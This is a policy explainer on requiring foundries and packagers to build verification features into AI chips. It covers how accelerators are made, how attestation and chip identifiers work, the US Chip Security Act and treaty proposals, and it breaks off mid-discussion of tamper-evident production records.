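# Requiring foundries and packagers to build verification features into AI chips

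## How an AI chip is made and where a verification feature can be added

An AI accelerator, such as NVIDIA's H100, is a chip package built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The package contains one or more logic dies, which are rectangles of silicon cut from a wafer, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Some bills and draft treaties would require every accelerator to leave the factory with a governance feature, meaning an identifier, key, circuit or piece of firmware that lets others verify what the chip is or does, or limit what it does. The plants that make and package the chip would certify that it has the feature.

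Whether a rule requiring verification features can work depends a good deal on how AI chips are made. Some features can only be added during design, months before a chip exists, while others can be added when the finished chip is tested, or even after a customer has bought it.

### From design to server

A few companies design most accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of both the world's HBM and its CoWoS capacity in 2025. CoWoS is TSMC's method of joining logic and memory in one package. All four companies rely on other companies' fabs, the plants that process silicon wafers.

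Engineers first write the chip's logic as code. Software turns the code into a list of logic gates and their connections, then turns that list into a layered image of the chip. The image goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures dies to other firms' designs. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on securing chip supply chains, explains that the foundry supplies the standard building blocks from which designers assemble the image, and that designers often license further blocks, such as memory controllers, from third parties. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell the programs that check one version of the design against the next, according to Wccftech. Any circuit that a governance feature needs, such as storage for a secret key, a small processor that checks firmware or a meter that counts operations, must be added during design or wait for the next revision of the chip.

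The next step is to make the photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern for each layer. The biggest chipmakers do this in-house. Semiconductor Engineering named Samsung, Intel, TSMC and GlobalFoundries as companies with enough volume to justify their own mask shops. Independent suppliers such as Photronics and Dai Nippon Printing also make masks. TrendForce (2025) reported that when Samsung began to outsource some masks, it outsourced those for low-end memory chips and kept the advanced ones. Masks print the same circuit in every die, so they can guarantee that each chip has a place to store a serial number, but they cannot give each chip a different number.

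The fab then builds up the circuit on the wafer, layer by layer. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* (2025) describes thousands of processing steps over several weeks. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, has about 90% of the world's leading-edge fabrication. NVIDIA's sustainability report for fiscal year 2026 lists TSMC and Samsung as foundries the company uses. The fab adds nothing unique to each chip at this stage, but it can log how many wafers it starts and finishes for a given design. That log is the earliest record against which anyone could later check the number of chips.

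At wafer test, probes touch each die while it is still part of the wafer. This is the plant's first chance to write something unique into each die, which it does by blowing fuses, on-chip elements that a tester can program only once and permanently. Open Se Cura, an open chip-design project, programs its device identifier at this point. The practice is old and routine. Electronic Products & Technology (2017) described a standard format for electronic chip identifiers, the most basic of which records the die's position on the wafer so that engineers can trace it from the wafer to the field. A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and the dies that passed go on to packaging.

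The packager joins logic to memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory stacks. In the CoWoS process, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes it, machines place tested logic and memory dies onto an interposer, a slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and an oven melts the solder that holds them there. The assembly then goes onto a substrate that connects it to the rest of the system. TSMC dominates this step too. I-Connect007 reported that all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan in October 2025, and that a plant the American packager Amkor is building in Arizona would probably not open until 2027 or 2028. Even wafers made in the United States therefore had to cross the Pacific for packaging. Packaging turns the parts into an accelerator that can be counted, and the useful record at this step is a list of the dies and memory stacks in each package.

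The finished package then goes through final test, which includes electrical, heat and functional checks. This is a natural stage at which to install secret keys and permanently switch the chip out of test mode. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the manual for an open-source security block that designers can build into their chips, describes the whole fuse-programming sequence from the viewpoint of a tester at this stage, though manufacturers can choose a different stage. Final test also involves more firms. TrendForce lists ASE, SPIL and KYEC among the Taiwanese packaging and test companies that stand to gain from a coming NVIDIA generation. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that may gain access to a chip between fabrication and delivery, which matters a great deal if any step in between involves a secret.

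In the last step, contract manufacturers mount the accelerators on boards and install the boards in servers. NVIDIA names Foxconn, Pegatron, Quanta, Wistron and Inventec as manufacturers for its Vera Rubin systems, and says 25 factory sites in Taiwan contribute rack components. The board also carries firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, which the maker can usually replace later with a signed update. A feature that needs only firmware can therefore be added after sale if the silicon already supports it.

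Some of these factories already certify hardware. NVIDIA installs a key in the switch trays of its server racks before delivery, and the authority that certifies each tray's identity has a separate instance for each manufacturing facility. The trays are not accelerators, and NVIDIA does this for its own and its customers' security, but plant-level certificates are already in use and a mandate could build on them.

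### How a chip proves what it is

Suppose an inspector in one country wants to check an accelerator in a data centre in another. The inspector's software, the verifier, sends the chip a request containing a fresh random number. The chip replies with a digitally signed report on its identity and firmware. The report includes the random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

A digital signature relies on two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The chip keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature from the report. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced this signature for exactly this report. The check fails if even one character of the report is changed, and no practical computation can recover the private key from the public key.

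So far the inspector has learned only that some private key signed the report. It could belong to a laptop. What closes the gap is a certificate, a short statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip, signed by a body the inspector already trusts, the certificate authority. In practice several certificates form a chain. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, traced the chain in the H100 and found five links:

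- an attestation certificate, for the key that signs reports
- a device identity certificate, for the key unique to that chip
- a provisioner certificate
- a model certificate
- NVIDIA's root certificate, which vouches for itself

Each certificate carries the signature of the one below it in the list. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate because the driver software that supplies the upper certificates in NVIDIA's hierarchy might be compromised. It also queries an NVIDIA online service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked (declared no longer valid).

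All of this depends on the private key staying inside the chip. The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds this key and on which the other security checks depend. In the H100, according to NVIDIA patents that Gu and colleagues examined, the factory burns the device identity key into fuses, and only one security processor can read it. Start-up begins from code that nobody can alter, and this code accepts only firmware with a valid signature, a check known as secure boot. Firmware with a valid signature can still contain a recently discovered flaw, so the verifier also needs to find out which version is running.

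An NVIDIA chip can produce a report that lets a verifier check its firmware and settings. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The verifier fetches the approved fingerprints, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files, and compares them with those in the report. If one does not match, the chip is not in an expected state. The whole procedure, from request to comparison, is called attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, customers who do not want to run it themselves can send the evidence to a cloud service that performs the final check and returns a signed result.

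NVIDIA's BlueField-3 networking processor receives only part of its attestation data in the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, production staff write a single certificate into write-protected memory to give the device a lasting identity. Each time the processor starts, it generates further certificates containing hashes of its hardware configuration and current firmware.

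NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so Gu and colleagues pieced together their account of the H100 from patents, talks, driver code and experiments. They could not establish which of two on-chip processors produces the attestation report. A successful attestation also proves only that a certified key signed the report; it does not strictly prove that the genuine chip did. If someone at the plant kept a copy of the key, a counterfeit chip or a computer program could pass the same test. Flashbots lists key installation and the honesty of whoever runs the attestation service among the most obvious weaknesses in the chain of trust. This matters for a mandate because that chain starts at the factory, which is also where a dishonest insider could do the most damage.

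### Identity, reporting and enforcement

Proposals differ widely in what they would have the chip do, and much of the disagreement about them comes down to this.

The least demanding requirement is that a chip can be identified. A number stored in the chip's fuses is enough for someone who has the chip in hand and trusts the equipment that reads it. To be identified remotely, the chip must sign a message with a secret key, because anyone can copy a number.

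Reporting goes further and shows what the chip is running or where it is. Firmware hashes in an attestation report are one example, and another is the location check described in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Servers at known places send the chip a brief signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow network or an uncooperative owner can make the chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, as long as the key that signs the reply is in the chip. Location checks therefore depend on identifying the chip, because without a key any computer close to the server could answer.

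An enforcement feature disables the chip or reduces its performance when some condition isn't met. CNAS gives two examples. The first limits how many chips can communicate at high bandwidth, so that a buyer cannot link exported accelerators into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The second is offline licensing, where the chip uses up a licence as it computes, then slows down or stops until it receives a new one.

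In an intermediate case, reports have consequences without any switch in the chip. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says that a verifier must grant or withhold something based on the result, and that results which are only logged do nothing for security. A cloud company can keep a machine off its network when it fails attestation. A government could refuse the next export licence to a customer whose chips have stopped responding to attestation requests. In both examples, people enforce the rules and can hear an explanation before they act.

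That helps, because mistakes do more harm as features get stronger. A misread serial number can be sorted out with a phone call. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and that large AI clusters need nearly every component working to run at all. An enforcement circuit with the same error rate would cause that loss automatically.

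CNAS notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the necessary features, and that some firms sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain chip functions remotely. But the makers designed these features to resist different attackers than a verification scheme would face. NVIDIA's design protects a cloud customer's data from the cloud operator. Gu and colleagues report that it excludes attacks in which someone opens the package and probes the connections inside, on the grounds that they are highly impractical. That seems reasonable in a busy commercial data centre, but less so for a smuggler or a state with a warehouse of chips and a year to spend on them. CNAS acknowledges that existing mechanisms would need significant hardening against well-resourced attackers.

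### Why proponents look to the factory

AI chips are hard to track after they are sold. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. It adds that American officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip after export. There are many buyers, and registering a new company to buy chips costs a few thousand dollars.

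The main argument for a manufacturing mandate is that every new chip has to pass through one of a few plants. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states might enforce an international AI agreement, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates advanced packaging, three firms make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. They propose tracking each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility, with a halt to production as the last resort, and they expect this to be technically sufficient today. They deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns, which would cause much of the resistance.

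Some of these narrow points are probably better places for a verification requirement than others. According to Epoch AI, the four big accelerator designers took over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. A rule for packaging plants would therefore apply almost entirely to AI accelerators, while a rule covering everything made at a leading-edge fab would mostly affect other products. The packaging rule would apply about eight weeks before the accelerators ship, compared with sixteen weeks for a rule on the logic die.

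TSMC does an overwhelming share of fabrication and packaging, but testing and assembly involve more companies, and final test is a natural stage for installing keys. The small number of plants is therefore a strong reason to think chips can be counted, but a weaker reason to think their keys can be kept secret. Verification features added at these plants would also cover only new chips made there, not accelerators made elsewhere or already in use.

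## Deciding which features to require and whom to bind

A mandate has to specify what every chip must be able to do and which company breaks the law if a chip falls short. The existing proposals differ on both points, mostly because they have different aims. Researchers writing about AI treaties want to account for every chip, so they start with the plants that make them. The US Congress wants to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China, and the bill it was close to passing in early December 2026 regulates exports and requires almost nothing of foundries.

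### Proposals for treaties and export licences

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for governments that want to check each other's large training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The company training the model would keep a record of the run, including the training data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the saved weights match a run the company has declared. The countries that produce chips would monitor the supply chain to account for every chip.

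The plants are included because of that last duty. Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so a company with ten thousand unlisted chips could train models on those and show inspectors a compliant data centre elsewhere. Shavit assumes an adversary who breaks the rules only when it can still appear to comply, and an incomplete list would make that possible.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a treaty that would require advanced chips to carry certain design features and identifiers. Inspectors would look for chips on their way to undeclared sites, chips already running there, and tampering with chips at known sites. Baker presents this as an illustration, not a policy recommendation.

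Baker's evidence comes from nuclear arms control, and it is mixed. The strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures. But an earlier system focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, although none of the weapons programmes behind them produced a weapon. The equivalent mistake with chips would be to check features carefully in registered data centres without knowing how many chips the plants had made.

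Two documents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, put more of the burden on production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) lists the capacities governments would need, including verification "that new chips have HEMs to spec". HEMs, or hardware-enabled mechanisms, are governance features that rely on the chip's hardware. Article VI of the institute's draft agreement on superintelligence (November 2025) would have an international body monitor chip production and track new AI chips until they reach a declared facility. A treaty would need both checks, because a plant could secretly sell some chips even if their features worked, or deliver every chip as declared with a feature that doesn't work.

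American think tanks have tended to tie features to trade. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) explored whether chips that now need an export licence could be exported without one if they carried suitable mechanisms, which would give designers a commercial reason to build them in. Its main examples were offline licences and a limit on which chips can be networked together. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argued that the security features already on chips need hardening, which is also mainly the designers' job. Neither approach does much about chips that are never exported.

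Fabs and packagers can't comply with a feature requirement on their own. They can count the chips they produce, but they can't add a security processor to NVIDIA's design. To comply, they would have to refuse to make or certify any chip whose design lacks the feature. The US foundry due diligence rule already gives them a limited gatekeeping role of this kind.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is much closer to becoming law than any of these proposals. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks's website, said that the bill would go into the manager's amendment to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization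 Act, the annual defence bill. Two related bills would be included, one restricting sales of advanced chips to China and the other concerning chipmaking machines.

By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that negotiators might release the text within days. The act had not become law as of 5 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence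 bill every year for more than half a century.

Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the House defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The final text may differ, but this wording shows how much the sponsors' demands had changed by then.

On enactment, the Secretary of Commerce begins an initial study of which "chip security mechanisms" could reliably show that someone has illegally diverted a chip, and what they would cost. The Secretary reports to Congress within 210 days and may also recommend looser export controls for products that include the mechanisms, which is close to the trade RAND had in mind.

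Under the main requirement, any covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country must have, within a year, a mechanism for reliably verifying whether it has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with the study's recommendations, and only with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, which in practice rules out anything that needs a new circuit.

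**What counts as a mechanism.** The list has four entries:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic declarations by a US-headquartered company, or another company the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks by timing signals to a trusted server, using software or firmware
- other methods that demonstrate "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

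The Secretary can require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in remarks Faisal quotes, said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged". The June text requires less than that, because a warehouse inventory could be enough. The U.S. House's August 2025 wording required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The June text broadened this location rule into a rule about diversion, with location checks as one option.

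The requirement covers accelerators and computers that fall under certain export-control categories and are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes central processing units and chips that mainly route network traffic.

**Reporting.** The final rule may require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), required the final rule to include this duty. The change matters because a smuggled chip may stop responding, and a missing response is useful only if someone has to report it.

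**Further mechanisms.** Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary studies improvements, including ways to prevent tampering. The study must consider whether each method would slow the chip or introduce new vulnerabilities, and estimate what it would cost to defeat the method at scale. The Secretary "may" then require improved mechanisms for exports, within two years of completing the study. According to Rehman, the May 2025 bill said "shall" and allowed one year for the study. Wording in the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have had the Secretary examine workload verification and ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips, but the June text mentions neither.

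**Records.** The Secretary may, but need not, keep a record of every exported product's location and user, and may require anyone involved in the product's design, manufacture, sale or distribution to supply the information.

The section doesn't direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a restriction on where the chip will work), or to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. The mechanism requirements apply to a company that fabricates a chip only if it also designs that chip. None of the section's requirements apply to products inside the United States. The Secretary can waive any of them after finding, among other things, that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

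The act would apply to exports. TSMC, which fabricates NVIDIA's chips but doesn't design them, would only have to provide information. NVIDIA would probably have to do the engineering, because exporters need a mechanism that works on its products. The act doesn't mention packagers separately, but the duty to provide information extends to anyone involved in manufacture. A company such as Intel, which fabricates some of its own designs, would not get the foundry exemption for those chips.

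The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, understood the March version much the same way. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes a requirement on exporters, plus a duty on other companies that produce, sell or transfer chips to provide information on request, which CBO expected them to have readily available. CBO estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough for ten more employees at BIS. That is a small staff for checking chips worldwide, which suggests that companies will do most of the verification themselves.

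If the act passes in December 2026 as Huizenga drafted it in June, the initial study would be due in July 2027, proposed rules in September and the first requirements in December. Improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, makes the same calculation and objects that AI is moving too fast for this schedule. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and advance notice would give a cheat time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

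### Objections to the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

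Foster's story is hearsay from a supporter of the bill, but NVIDIA's conduct has since made it easier to believe. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

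After that announcement, it is hard to argue that software can't locate chips. A better objection is that the announcement gives no results from anyone trying to cheat, and a customer who installs the tool and wants to pass an audit is an easy case. The tool also still covers few chips. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of specialised AI chips, and sales have grown enormously since.

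The new rule would catch some smugglers and miss others, depending on what kind of business they claim to be. If the Malaysian shell company that fooled inspectors with 2,400 chips had called itself a neocloud, it would now have to run Fleet Intelligence, and its chips would either stop reporting or report from somewhere they shouldn't be. NVIDIA's announcement would not have required the tool if the company had claimed to be a bank training its own models.

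In September 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which assesses whether location verification is viable, cost-effective and useful for enforcement. Cost-effectiveness and enforcement value are more useful tests than feasibility alone, because a method that works on every chip might still be a poor investment if BIS has nobody to follow up the alarms.

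Until recently, NVIDIA also disputed that there was a problem. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold controlled H100s. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to cooperate. That concession weakens the case for relying on voluntary tools.

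NVIDIA's more serious argument is about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches and should never have them. He argued that anyone who discovers a flaw or secret control built permanently into hardware can use it, including hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found weaknesses. He accepted that tools for finding or wiping a lost phone are useful, because they are optional software that the owner controls.

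The June text answers much of this argument. Under its limits, the act does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or new hardware for location checks, or to meaningfully undermine a product's cybersecurity. Supporters add that software for location checks can be open to inspection and use the secure channels operators already use to manage their chips. Fleet Intelligence looks much like the kind of software Reber said he could accept.

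But the limits only prevent anyone from reading the act as an order to install a kill switch. They don't forbid one, and they leave the government's other export-control powers untouched, so a designer worried about future demands would want an explicit prohibition. Reber's objection is also much stronger against a treaty that did put an enforcement circuit in every chip.

China was suspicious before Congress had passed anything. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The U.S. House redraft containing the kill-switch language is dated about two weeks earlier. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. Neither the denial nor a clause in an American bill lets a Chinese engineer check the chips, and the buyer bears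 the risk if both are wrong.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports Beijing's criticism, which grew when the Senate moved to include the three chip bills in its defence bill in July 2026. China has its own reasons to oppose export controls, but any foreign government has grounds to distrust a feature that Washington controls. Foreign buyers who share that distrust have a reason to choose other chips. An international body that let each member examine the feature's design would be more reassuring than a promise from one supplier or one state.

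Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reports that a group of firms that track shipments of sensitive technology backed the bill in June. These firms know the practical work well, but they would presumably also gain customers from the law. Their support is therefore better evidence that a market exists than that location checks can withstand a capable smuggler.

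### What software can do and what must start at the factory

Whether a manufacturing mandate is worth its cost depends on how much verification is possible without one. An H100 already has a secret key from the factory and accepts only signed firmware. Software can therefore use the key to answer a location check, so a government can get location checks on chips that customers already have, with no change at the fab. The table shows how far software on existing chips can meet other goals.

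| Goal | What software on existing chips can do | What needs a change at manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a cooperative customer still has an exported chip | Answer location and identity checks, if the chip has a key | Nothing, except for models without a suitable key |
| Notice that a smuggler has taken a chip | Reveal an unexpected location or a missing reply | Very little, because people must investigate the silence |
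| Stop a well-funded attacker from forging replies | Fix flaws in firmware | Stronger physical protection for the key |
| Count every chip a plant has made | Count only the chips that report | Identifiers and complete production records |
| Show a rival state what a chip has been training | Possibly log the activity | Hardware that both sides trust to protect the logs |
| Limit use without the owner's consent | Apply limits through signed firmware, if the owner can't avoid it | Often a dedicated circuit |

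There is a strong case for starting with software to detect smuggling. The exporter knows which chips it sold and who bought them, so the government starts with a list of chips and buyers. The test is whether each chip replies from a plausible location. A missing reply may be due to a broken server or a careless technician, but it gives BIS a lead to investigate. A duty on exporters suits this job well, and waiting for a new chip design would delay the checks for no obvious benefit.

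Software is much weaker against a state that controls both the data centre and the people working in it. Such a state can open packages, study keys for months and keep chips off any network that reports to foreigners. Better key storage would make forgery harder, and the designer has to include it before the foundry makes the masks. It would not reveal chips that the state had never declared. To find those, inspectors need production records, as in Shavit's system and Article VI of the draft agreement, and the records must include chips that are never exported. The Chip Security Act would not cover any accelerator in the United States, an exemption that no other party to a treaty could accept.

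Activity logs fall in between. Shavit wanted to limit changes to existing hardware, and some current chips might be able to run the logging firmware after an update. Signed firmware from NVIDIA may satisfy a government checking its own companies, but a government checking a rival country would want to know who controls the signing key, who inspected the circuit and whether the plant altered it before trusting the logs. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would put a secure, programmable processor beside or inside each accelerator, are meant for this harder case.

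Treaty advocates still have a reason to care about the weaker American bill. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system whose authorities can expand. The bill's optional register of exported chips could be such a start. Rehman wants to make it compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. But a register built from export records would still omit domestic chips and any that left a plant unrecorded, so a treaty would also have to require fabs and packagers to record each chip as they make it.

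## Giving every chip an identifier and keeping a complete record

A register that covers domestic chips as well as exports has to start in the fab, with the first permanent number a die receives. Chipmakers have used these numbers for years to trace faults, and the leading foundries very probably hold most of the records a mandate would need. Those records can show that a particular chip came from a particular plant, but it is much harder to show that the plant has listed every chip it made.

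### The number in the fuses

The usual identifier, an electronic chip identifier (ECID), records which wafer a chip came from and its position on that wafer. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a typical 64-bit ECID. It uses 24 bits for the lot (a batch of wafers that go through the fab together), 6 for the wafer within the lot, and 16 for the die's X and Y coordinates on the wafer. The other 18 bits are spare. Microchip's *Signature Row* describes serial numbers with the same three parts.

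An address has an advantage over a random serial number because anyone who knows the wafer's layout can list every address in advance. If a wafer has 60 positions and the record has 58 entries, two dies are missing and an inspector can tell which two. A mandate should add a code for the plant, since two foundries might use the same lot number. Electronic Products & Technology notes that makers can add fields to the standard format, so it has room for this code.

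Blowing the fuses at wafer test takes a little tester time. A patent application on uspto.report lists a time of 0.75 seconds for the PlayStation 3's processor, and at that rate one tester would need twelve and a half hours to number 60,000 dies.

To read the number, an inspector uses the chip's test access port, a set of four or five pins usually called JTAG. According to IEEE's *Standard Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture*, the equipment feeds in an instruction one bit at a time, then reads the result out the same way. The inspector needs access to the circuit board but doesn't have to open the chip package. Manufacturers often lock a chip's test mode at the end of final testing, so a mandate should specify that the identifier stays readable. The processor in a Microchip part can also read its own number. A similar arrangement would let software collect numbers from a whole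 data centre, although a dishonest owner could alter the software.

IEEE (2013), the standard that defines the port, added an optional instruction for reading an ECID. An older instruction reads the maker, part number and version, which are the same for every chip of a given type. SC Magazine's *detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* calls ECIDs "far from universal", though they have caught on in complex devices such as processors. The leading plants could probably meet a requirement to number every accelerator with little effort, but the IEEE standard doesn't impose one.

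Changing the number afterwards is difficult. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, explains that an attacker with electrical access can blow more fuses but can't restore a blown one. To write any number they like, the attacker has to strip the packaging, rework the circuit with a focused ion beam and reseal the chip, which would be slow to repeat on thousands of chips. Laboratories can look for damage or for traces of the acid used to remove the packaging, although Cankaya found no published work showing that the acid test catches this kind of tampering.

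Microwave Journal warns that an attacker may be able to make an illegitimate number look legitimate by blowing fuses that are still intact. Blowing a fuse changes a 0 to a 1, so a number ending in 0101 can become 0111 or 1101 but never 0011. A designer can prevent this by storing each bit next to its opposite, so that 0 becomes 01 and 1 becomes 10. Blowing another fuse then turns a pair into 11, which is never a valid pair. This doubles the number of fuses from 64 to 128, a trivial addition to an AI chip.

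Copying an identifier is a bigger problem than rewriting one. Microwave Journal describes counterfeiters who obtain blank devices and program them with the number of a genuine unit. Blank AI dies are harder to find than blank microcontrollers because they have to come from the designer's own foundry, but that is the case that matters most for a mandate. Someone who took dies from the line before the tester numbered them could give each one the number of a registered chip, and inspectors would notice only if they saw both chips. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019), a paper on memory chips, describes ECIDs as susceptible to tampering. An identifier alone is enough to look a chip up in a record, but proving that the chip replying is the one in the record requires a secret key.

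### Which dies are in which package

A finished accelerator contains several numbered parts. JEDEC, the standards body for memory, requires each HBM stack to carry a 34-bit serial number and codes for its maker and the place, year and week of manufacture. Test equipment reads this information through a separate port, which Cadence says has been part of HBM from the beginning through HBM3.

The packager therefore doesn't have to invent numbers for the parts. It has to record which parts went into which package, a record known as the package's genealogy. An invented entry might look like this:

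- package 000417, packaging plant 12
- logic die from lot 8812, wafer 7, position (5, 3)
- logic die from lot 8812, wafer 9, position (2, 6)
- eight memory stacks, each with its maker and serial number
- passed final test

The two logic dies come from different wafers because the packager takes good dies from whichever wafers have them. After a wafer is cut, only a die's fuses and the plant's files record where on the wafer it was. Packagers track dies using one map that shows which wafer positions held good dies and another that shows where the machine placed each die on the next carrier or substrate. Software links the two maps.

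SEMI, an association of companies in chip manufacturing, publishes the common format for these maps, known as E142, currently as the *Specification for Substrate Mapping* (2025). Sun reported in *Standard for Substrate Mapping Recently Updated* that a 2020 revision extended the format beyond dies to raw materials and some process settings. SEMI also planned to describe the layout of complex assemblies in layers, so that a plant could mark a whole package as failed when one die in it failed.

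SEMI's T23 standard, *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (2019), covers a device's identifier from the device's manufacture to its use in a finished system. The standard applies to single chips and to packages with several dies, and works with both ECIDs and codes printed on the package.

Engineers wrote these standards to find out why customers' chips fail, and companies choose whether to adopt them. SEMI acknowledges that an earlier unwillingness to share device information held back end-to-end tracing. Plants have good reason to be reluctant, since a full record reveals yield (the share of dies that work), which is valuable information for competitors and for customers negotiating prices. A mandate could reuse the formats, but it would have to make the records compulsory, settle who may read them, and provide some way to catch plants that falsify them.

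The industry has begun to discuss that last point. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarises a talk in which AMD's Prabhu Jayanna argued that every major manufacturing step should leave a secure record for independent auditors to check. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more elaborate system in which manufacturers register each die and package in a shared ledger. A transfer counts only when the recipient confirms it, which helps to reveal theft in transit. The recipient also reads each chip's number and flags any that are missing from the ledger.

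Valapu and colleagues recognise that a company may falsify or omit entries, so they propose a reputation score that makes honest firms' products easier to sell. The score may deter a distributor worried about next year's orders, but it would have much less effect on a plant whose government had told it to omit chips from the record.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the record

Cankaya's proposal addresses a narrower threat, that someone alters an accurate record after it is made. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process. Cankaya argues that insiders who can photograph secret processes could perhaps also edit a production database to help smugglers hide the origin of diverted chips. Smuggling can involve large sums. In December 2025, American authorities shut down a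 network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips to China.

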